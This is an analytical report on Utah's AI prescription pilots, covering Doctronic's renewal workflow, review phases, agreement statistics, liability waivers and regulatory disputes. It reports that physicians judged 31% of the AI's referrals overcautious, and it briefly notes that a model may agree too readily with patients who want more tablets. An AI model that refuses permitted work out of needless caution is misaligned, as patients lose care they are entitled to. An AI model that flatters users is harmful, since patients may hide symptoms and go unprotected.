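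In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within them, provided that the hospitals can get the information they need about the AI. One reason they give is that a system's performance can vary greatly from place to place. Hospital liability seems the best answer for faults that no single case reveals, since a hospital can compare hundreds of patients and can refuse to buy a product whose developer won't share its test results. Confounding would still make it hard for the hospital to tell from its own records whether the advice had helped.

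The American Medical Association's proposed liability shield might protect physicians less than it appears to. It would cover physicians who use a product as intended, but developers who want the exemption from device law must intend for a professional to review the basis of each recommendation. A physician who approved a harmful dose without that review may not have used the product as intended.

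## Utah's AI prescription pilots: what the systems may decide and the first results

In January 2026, the New York start-up Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for patients in Utah. At first a physician had to approve each renewal, but the plan was for the AI to later send renewals to pharmacies itself. Utah permits this through a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, a time-limited contract under which the state does not enforce specified rules against a supervised AI product. The state has since authorised pilots by other companies, including Nolla Health, which uses AI to issue first prescriptions. These require making a diagnosis as well as choosing a drug.

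The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. Schedule B, the company's proposal, describes how the service works.

### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

A man who has run out of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and has no refills left can seek a renewal through Doctronic. The software must first tell him that he is dealing with AI, how Doctronic will use his data and how to complain to the state. He then opens a free account and verifies his identity through an outside service, which also stops people from getting extra renewals under several accounts. Next, he photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is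 his. If it can't, the process ends and he gets an email address for technical support.

Next, the software checks Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the request goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. This could happen if the patient photographed an old bottle after his doctor had halved the dose.

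If the records agree, the AI interviews the patient. It asks how he takes the drug and why, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, symptoms, recent illnesses, and any laboratory tests that were due. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the request to a physician. It must refer the request if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or he may have a complication from the drug. He can also ask for a physician at any point.

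An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy the patient chose, with a label showing that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician instead of filling it. Doctronic also uses a language model to check the conversations for mistakes. It can find advice that contradicts a guideline, but not a fact that the patient never mentioned.

The AI can therefore only renew the same drug at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer the case to a person. It may not start a drug, replace one or change a dose. If the man's blood pressure has fallen too low on amlodipine, the right decision may be a smaller dose, but the AI can only refer him to someone who can make that decision. Patients may also have only a limited number of renewals of each drug before they must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

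The signed drug list has 192 entries. Most treat common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, asthma and depression, and some are vitamins or ordinary painkillers. The list has no injectable drugs, including insulin, and the agreement excludes controlled substances. The original list did include a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence, but the state later removed it and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, leaving 190 entries, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health law and policy, considers most of the drugs low risk. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Too much of either can cause a major bleed, and too little can lead to a stroke.

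### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The important change comes between phases 1 and 2. In phase 1, a physician must accept the AI's advice before anything happens. In phase 2, physicians still review every case, but the patient may already have taken the drug for several days by then. Phase 3 adds a quarterly analysis of referred cases and an annual review, but at least 90% of renewals get no physician review.

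Some press accounts of the phases differ from the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases, much weaker than the agreement's review of all 1,000 patients. In January, Medical Economics (2026) gave the phase 1 threshold as 250 in each drug class, while the agreement set it at 250 patients in total. The state has since adopted a rule much like the one Medical Economics reported. Each group of medicines now moves to phase 2 separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

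This is a substantial improvement. The drug list has nine classes, so if the groups follow them, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of about 250. If physicians find no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If the 250 had been spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have had about 28, and even with no dangerous errors found in those 28, the true rate could still be one in ten. Under the old rule, the AI could have begun renewing blood thinners unsupervised largely because of its record with antacids and allergy tablets.

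The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, all from phase 1. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the drug was still suitable, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. The table converts the percentages to numbers per 100 requests.

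| | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 4 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal | 2 |
| **AI referred the request to a physician** | **28** |
| Physician thought the referral appropriate | 19 |
| Physician thought the referral overcautious | 9 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither its report nor TechTarget's gives the number of cases. If the sample were 200 requests, for example, the 91% figure would have a confidence interval of about 85% to 95%.

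The state and the company can also cite a figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of the two physicians accepted. The 91% figure is fairer, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the AI's score but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 66 undisputed renewals, and had questioned them at the same 9% rate as the first physicians, only about 60 of the 72 would have had two approvals, or 83%.

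Some disagreement is normal. The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This makes it unlikely that the AI was approving renewals most physicians would find absurd, which is useful to know about a new system, but the figures can establish little more.

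The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention that a hospital had stopped one of his drugs, the AI and the physician would both approve its renewal, and their decisions would count as an agreement. The reviewers worked for the company and were reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made. In the experiments described earlier, physicians who saw a recommendation tended to move towards it, even when it was wrong. As with insulin dosing, a high rate of agreement does not show whether patients did well.

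Doctronic's evidence from before the pilot has similar limits. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both Doctronic founders co-wrote the study. Deciding how to treat a new sore throat is also a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

A harder test could use actors who request renewals while posing as patients with a hidden problem, such as someone on apixaban who mentions black stools (a sign of internal bleeding) only when asked. The testers would know the right answer, and no real patient would be at risk. Outside testers have already tried to break the system. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page with an update after about three months, reports that they found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that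 the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

By then, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In every case where the AI and a physician disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, but physicians were still checking every renewal, so these results reflect the work of both the AI and the physicians. Three months is also too short for some harms to appear, such as a slow decline in kidney function.

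Physicians thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious, a downside of the system's safety. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. The same adjustment could also make it approve some of the 19 requests in every 100 that physicians thought the AI was right to refer. To find out, Doctronic would need to rerun old cases through the adjusted system and count how many of the overcautious referrals and how many of the correct ones it now approves.

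There is even less evidence of benefit. At three months the office had no robust data, only anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages. Supporters of the pilot often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of that problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals would not help patients who can't afford their medicines, or those who have them but don't take them.

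The office has begun an independent review of the results. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the findings or any later figures.

### Why a renewal is still a treatment decision

Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as repetitive administrative work. Critics disagree, including the state's medical board, which asked Utah to suspend the pilot, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026). The American College of Physicians points out that a physician may discover that a condition is getting worse when a patient requests a refill.

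The critics are right that a renewal repeats an earlier choice for a patient who has changed since, partly because of the drug. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, can gradually lower potassium in the blood, and very low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. A woman's potassium might be 4.1 mmol/L when she starts the drug, 3.6 after three months and 3.1 after six, which is below the normal range. She may still feel well. Renewing the prescription would be reasonable at three months but risky at six, yet the pharmacy's record would show the same drug collected on time in both cases.

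In the terms used for the sepsis systems, the AI's description of the patient's state leaves out the variable that should determine the action. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) examines this problem by contrasting Surescripts, which records what a pharmacy dispensed, with a full medical record, which documents the course of the patient's care. The full record may show declining kidney function in someone taking metformin for diabetes, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. It may also contain a hospital letter stopping a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. Doctronic asks patients about recent changes, but few people know their kidney results.

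Doctronic sends its renewals to Surescripts but does not alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Some doctors limit refills so that the patient has to come back for a check. An automatic renewal removes that reason to return, and the doctor may not know that the drug was renewed.

The office considered three ways to deal with the missing records:

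- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the platform.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these steps, but patients can decline both and still get the renewal. The company records why they declined.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

It recommended B, partly because ordinary care often falls short of the ideal too. A Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission, and in busy practices a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a patient's history matters most in long-term disease. An emergency refill also covers a single gap, usually about a month, while Doctronic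 can supply 90 days and then renew again.

The office also worried that Option A, the stricter rule, would shut out patients who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But these patients could still qualify by taking the free appointment. If Doctronic has enough physicians to hold the appointments, Option A would exclude only those who refused or were unable to take one.

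Another of the office's reasons is harder to accept. It argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list contains levothyroxine, metformin and spironolactone, and doctors ordinarily check thyroid function, kidney function and potassium respectively in patients who take them. Later in the same memorandum, the office proposes laboratory checks for other drugs on the list:

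| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Before each renewal, ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" goes to a physician. The first supply lasts 30 days, a physician sees the patient at about day 90 and reviews the case twice a year after that, and current laboratory results must be on file |
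| Methylprednisolone and prednisone (steroids) | No automatic renewal of short tapering courses. Long-term prednisone requires a physician visit at day 60 and every three months, with checks for effects on blood glucose, bones and the adrenal glands |
| Chlorthalidone | A blood test of salts and kidney function on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

Each rule addresses a way the patient's condition can change between renewals. Flecainide can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, especially in someone whose heart has been damaged since the original prescription. A patient who asks for another short course of prednisone may be having a second asthma attack, which calls for a new assessment. But patients on long-term prednisone stop making enough of their own steroid hormone, so stopping the drug suddenly can be dangerous. An overcautious referral can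 therefore harm them if the physician takes a week to reply.

Together, the rules amount to a simple dynamic treatment regime that experts wrote by hand. They return the decision to a physician when it is likely to change and leave it to the AI in between. Nobody has tested whether day 90 is the right time for a visit, and Fast Track's designers likewise had little to guide their cut-offs for home visits. The rule for blood thinners does not name ticagrelor, even though that drug is on Doctronic's list and also raises the risk of bleeding, and the rule for chlorthalidone does not mention the other diuretics.

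The state has removed flecainide. Its slides for the medical board list stronger requirements for records and a clarified process for certain drugs, but not which of the proposed visits and laboratory checks are now mandatory.

### Narrower renewals: Legion and August

Legion Health's pilot covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce lists drugs the AI may not renew, including benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The AI must pass the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

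Legion's phases resemble Doctronic's but require a minimum rate of agreement between physicians and the AI. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance, and the AI passes if they agree with it on more than 98% of them, which allows four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the agreement rate must be above 99%. Doctronic's AI would have failed the first test, since its agreement rate of 91% means about 22 disagreements in 250 requests.

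A numerical standard is better than none, because the company and the state can't argue afterwards about whether the results were good enough. But the Doctronic data suggest that physicians reviewing the same renewal often disagree, so even a very good system might miss a 98% pass mark unless the cases are simple or the reviewers have stopped objecting. Legion would have more reason to trust a high score if some of the reviewed cases contained planted errors that the reviewers caught.

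August AI, a health companion app, has permission to handle routine refills. It had not started by 8 October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

### Nolla and the first prescription for acne

Nolla's AI decides whether an adult has mild or moderate acne and which treatment to give. The patient submits face photographs and answers a fixed set of questions, and the AI then chooses only from treatment plans approved in advance. The company announced on 5 October 2026 that the state had authorised the pilot, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Prices start at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

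All the drugs, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, are applied to the skin. The AI may not prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. The software must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those who have severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the drugs.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians check a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy instead says that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and that later reviews are weekly and then monthly. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time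 and must have blocked every case it should have.

The strength of the second condition depends on how many patients should have been blocked. If 10 of the first 100 patients should have been blocked and the AI caught all 10, its true miss rate could still be about one in four. The office refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot advances, which would be more convincing than 100. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. That already exceeds the pass mark, but the figure is the company's own and has the same weaknesses as Doctronic's.

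### Is a first prescription riskier than a renewal?

An AI has to do more to write a first prescription than to renew one. A patient asking for a renewal already has a diagnosis from a clinician and has usually taken the drug without serious trouble. Nolla's AI has to make the diagnosis itself, and rosacea and other conditions can look like acne in a photograph. It also has no record of how the patient's skin reacts to the drug.

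How much harm a mistake does depends more on the drug, as a comparison of two requests shows.

| | Renewing apixaban | Starting tretinoin cream |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the diagnosis | A clinician, earlier | The AI |
| Has the patient taken the drug before? | Yes | Usually not |
| Likely harm if the AI wrongly approves | Serious bleeding | Irritated skin, or a delay in treating another condition |
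| Likely harm if the AI wrongly refuses | A gap in treatment, which can lead to a stroke | The acne continues |
| Can the patient see a problem early? | Often not | Usually |

A patient whose face burns from the acne cream can stop using it, and the skin normally recovers. A brain bleed caused by a blood thinner may be irreversible. Nolla can also request new photographs after a few weeks and compare them with the first set to measure directly whether the treatment worked. Doctronic has no similar check for a patient on a blood thinner. On these grounds, the acne pilot looks safer than the riskiest part of the renewal pilot, even though the first prescription made the headlines.

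The office says it is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. If it applied this principle consistently, it would rank drugs by the consequences of an error and require longer supervision for some renewals than for some first prescriptions. Doctronic's new group-by-group rule partly follows this principle, but it still sets the same threshold of 250 for blood thinners as for vitamins.

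The thresholds will matter more as Utah permits more uses. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which accepting one use of AI leads quickly to much wider use. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown the system is safe, and the state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

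## Who answers for an AI-issued prescription in Utah

Suppose Doctronic's AI renews a woman's prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner, and no physician sees the renewal before the pharmacy fills it. She has begun taking ibuprofen daily for a sore knee. This makes bleeding more likely, but the AI does not account for it. Two weeks later she is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing agency would not pursue the company for practising without a licence or discipline the physician named on the prescription, but the woman could still sue.

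### What the state agreed not to enforce

Two state bodies signed the agreement in October 2025. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the pilots, and the Division of Professional Licensing licenses Utah's doctors and can discipline them. Only the Division gave up any powers. In the text that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published, the Division promises not to:

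- treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice
- enforce certain telehealth rules against the AI, provided that it follows the interview and referral steps in Doctronic's proposal
- take action for unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber

These promises cover only renewals of the listed drugs, not Doctronic's other services, such as its $39 video visits. The promise about unlicensed practice lasts only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. If the AI raised a patient's dose, which it is not allowed to do, the Division could act against the company.

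The waivers concern professional discipline, which serves a different purpose from a lawsuit.

| | Professional discipline | Civil liability |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the case | The Division of Professional Licensing | The injured patient |
| Purpose | To protect future patients, for instance by suspending a licence | To compensate the patient |
| Does someone have to be injured? | No | Yes |
| Effect of the agreement | Waived for the named prescriber and for AI renewals that follow the agreement | None |

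One of the telehealth exemptions could still make a lawsuit harder. Telehealth providers in Utah normally have to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts the AI from this duty. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision, so the evidence should exist, but the woman with the ulcer might have to rely on federal privacy law or a court order to get it.

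### The physician named on the prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its FAQ that every renewal goes to the pharmacy under a physician's licence. The office says this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for these professionals "are untouched".

That is hard to reconcile with the agreement. The Division promised not to discipline a provider who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. A physician who meets those conditions cannot lose a licence over the woman's renewal, even though the physician's name is on her bottle.

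During phase 1, the clause probably protects few physicians, because one who approves a renewal before it is sent does more than serve as the named prescriber. The clause becomes important in phase 2, when physicians review renewals only after the AI has sent them. The Division could probably still discipline a physician for a careless review, since the clause covers only being the named prescriber.

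Without such a clause, few physicians would agree to lend their names to prescriptions for patients they have never assessed, because doing so could ordinarily count as unprofessional conduct. It would also be unfair to discipline them for decisions they were never meant to make. But the condition about contact creates a bad incentive. On a plain reading, a physician who phones a patient about a worrying renewal, or takes a pharmacist's call about it, loses the protection. The Division is unlikely to punish anyone for a sensible phone call, but the rule should favour physicians who make one.

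Because most licensing action is ruled out, the state's main sanction is to end the pilot. The office can demand a plan to correct a breach, and it can terminate the agreement at any time and for any reason. This gives it strong leverage over Doctronic, although closing the whole service would be a clumsy response to one careless renewal.

The woman could try to sue the named physician as well as the company. She would have to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, and a physician who had never heard of her would deny it. The name on the prescription would be her best evidence. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a duty exists.

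### Doctronic's terms of service

The agreement confirms in two places that injured people keep their legal remedies, but Doctronic tried to take most of those remedies away in its terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in a memorandum of 6 May 2026 that, under the terms, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and its services create no doctor-patient relationship. The terms also excluded liability for harm from delayed care and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under that cap, a patient who had paid for a single $39 video visit could recover at most $200.

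The office objected that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It worried that a court might read the terms as limiting the company's duty of care. American courts often refuse to enforce waivers of liability for medical negligence, but a patient's lawyer would first have to persuade the court to reject the waiver, and few lawyers would take on a case that might be worth $200.

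The office proposed these changes:

- remove the malpractice clause and put nothing in its place
- delete the denial of a doctor-patient relationship for AI renewals
- state that the cap on damages does not apply to claims about AI renewals

It also wanted similar revisions to related disclaimers elsewhere in the terms.

The state seems to have acted on these proposals, but it is unclear how far. Slides the state prepared for the medical board list "Terms and conditions updates to clarify liability" among improvements to the pilot. By late October 2026, the office stated in its FAQ that companies may not "broadly" disclaim liability for medical harm in their user terms. But the only changes to Doctronic's contract mentioned on that page are the new phase 2 rule and the removal of two drugs from the list. The state does not appear to have published the revised terms, so it is not possible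 to confirm that Doctronic made all three changes. Because the FAQ says "broadly", a company could also drop a general disclaimer but keep a cap on damages.

The insurance requirements have a similar gap. The office says its agreements require companies either to carry malpractice insurance covering AI or to self-insure. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such clause and requires only that the company have enough financial resources. The office's list of changes does not mention adding one. Self-insurance means paying claims from the company's own money, and the office gives no minimum amount. A patient with a large claim against a young company could therefore win in court and still collect little. The state has better protection, because Doctronic agreed to hold the office and the Division harmless from claims arising from the pilot.

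### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division, had no part in approving the pilot. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members learned of it from news reports in January, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). That was more than two months after the state signed the agreement.

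On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that each refill requires clinical reassessment, because a practitioner may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. It warned that without reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such pilot before it began.

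The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Division and the office pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that many of their suggestions had been adopted. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and added in a footnote that writing such a letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the intent of Utah's open-meetings law.

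The directors had a reasonable answer for the pilot as it stood in April, when a physician made the final decision each time. Their answer was weaker for the later stage, when physicians would no longer review renewals in advance. They promised that the AI would have to prove consistently safe first, but the main measure so far, agreement with physician reviewers, cannot detect information that a patient never gave the AI. The open-meetings complaint is about how the board wrote its letter and doesn't affect whether refills are safe.

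The state has the stronger legal position because a pilot needs approval from the agency that regulates the profession, here the Division, but not the board's consent. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, the office's director, described redrawing the lines between professions as his department's "core expertise".

Even so, events support the board's view that the state should have consulted it earlier. In its May memorandum, the office attributes its proposed rules for higher-risk drugs, including the removal of flecainide, to concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. Earlier medical reviewers had left all of these drugs on the list.

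The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and sees proposals before approval. The group can identify risks, suggest changes and help find specialists, but the office does not describe it as having the power to block a pilot.

### Wider access and the case against it

The American Medical Association objected from the start. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, and that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes more specific worries that people with substance use disorders might manipulate the system and that the AI might miss subtle signs or drug interactions that a physician would catch. Excluding controlled substances makes manipulation less rewarding, but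 missed signs are harder to guard against when the AI cannot examine the patient.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, told the Associated Press that such opposition comes mainly from economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Doctors may well have a financial interest in keeping renewals, and Doctronic has one in automating them, but neither affects whether an AI can recognise a patient at risk of bleeding.

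The main argument for the pilot is access. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and some have no providers. The office notes that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, whereas the AI could renew a prescription in minutes. A man whose doctor has retired and whose blood pressure tablets are about to run out could benefit, because a renewal based on incomplete information may be safer for him than having no tablets.

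The argument is weaker for patients who already have a regular doctor. Doctronic's proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how physicians can save two hours a day by writing year-long prescriptions. These would give stable patients much of the same convenience, and the doctor who knows them would decide when they should come back. The AI is most useful to people without a doctor, but probably nobody else is monitoring their condition, so the free optional appointment would add the most safety for them.

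Some critics accept AI prescribing in principle but object to how Utah introduced it. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Health Affairs Forefront, 2026) that companies are defining their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and promising to study performance after launch. He compares this with American medicine before medical schools had common standards, when doctors' training varied widely. The Flexner Report, a 1910 survey of the schools, exposed the problem and prompted reform.

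Bressman proposes licensing AI systems somewhat as states license doctors, with competence tests before practice and monitoring afterwards, under a common national standard. Exams alone would not be enough, because a model can answer the questions well and still invent facts, behave unpredictably or agree too readily with the user. Agreeing too readily is especially dangerous in renewals, because a patient who wants more tablets has a reason to play down a symptom.

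The office says companies do not set their own benchmarks, because the state must approve them. This is a poor defence of the Doctronic agreement, which sets no minimum scores. The March analysis *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in JAMA Health Forum, credited the state with meaningful safeguards. It also found limited evidence from before the launch and unresolved questions about accountability, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

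Licensing would not settle who pays for an injury, and the threat of losing a licence would not deter an AI, so the penalty would have to fall on the company. However, a regulator could suspend a faulty system for every patient at once, which it cannot do when thousands of doctors make the same mistake. Utah is considering a similar licensing model and, in slides for its medical board, asks for help evaluating it. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate training and the state would monitor a "digital residency".

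The national standard Bressman wants seems unlikely to come soon. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services under state law, often using a template from the Cicero Institute.

### Is the software a medical device?

Doctronic and Utah treat prescription renewals as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, has suggested that they may be right, according to Medbound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Bressman argues that the software is a medical device under the FDA's guidance. If so, Doctronic would normally need the agency's permission to offer it.

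An activity can be medical practice, which states regulate, and still involve a device regulated by the FDA. For example, a doctor who changes an insulin dose is practising medicine, but the FDA regulates the software that adjusts an insulin pump. Utah's authority over prescribing therefore does not by itself exempt Doctronic's software from device law. The decision-support exemption is unlikely to apply from phase 2 onwards, because no professional reviews renewals before they take effect. Bressman seems to have the better argument, but only the FDA or a court can settle the question.

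The FDA does not appear to have ruled on any of the Utah pilots. In July 2026 a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. The statement neither approved the Utah programme nor objected to it. UpDoc had already announced FDA clearance for its diabetes software, so the spokesperson may have been using "chatbot" narrowly. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

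The Next Web (2026) notes that the agreement does not require the FDA to be satisfied before the pilot expands. But Doctronic is still subject to all federal law and responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. If the FDA decided the software was an unauthorised device, the agreement with Utah would be no defence.

Federal drug law also requires a pharmacist to have a prescription from a licensed practitioner before dispensing a prescription drug. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article on whether AI prescribing could violate this rule. The office maintains that a licensed practitioner still issues each order, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. No court appears to have decided whether a protocol is enough. The office's position also conflicts with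 the named-prescriber clause, because federal law requires the physician to be a genuine prescriber, while Utah's waiver protects only a physician who merely lends a name.

### After the first twelve months

The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing, until about 24 October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the end, and the office had to answer before the agreement expired. The office now says it may grant up to two such extensions, which could keep the pilot going until October 2028.

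It is not clear whether the office granted an extension. On 24 October, its FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision, with no automatic renewal. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have announced an extension or the end of the pilot, so no new terms are available. An extension would fit the state's general direction, since Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported on 6 October that it had just approved three more health pilots.

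The criteria for extensions give little indication of what Doctronic would have to show. Under *Utah Admin. Code 166-72-7*, in the version current in January 2025, the office may consider whether the pilot has been useful to its research programme, whether more could be learned, and whether new AI laws are likely. It may also consider "any other relevant factor". The rule does not name patient safety, so the office could consider it only under that last criterion.

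If the agreement lapsed, the Division could again treat renewals by the AI alone as unlicensed practice, though Doctronic's physicians could still prescribe through ordinary telehealth visits. Doctronic would also have owed the office a final report by late November on any injuries, lawsuits and complaints. If the office extended the agreement, it had an obvious opportunity to add the insurance requirement and the limits on liability disclaimers to Doctronic's contract.
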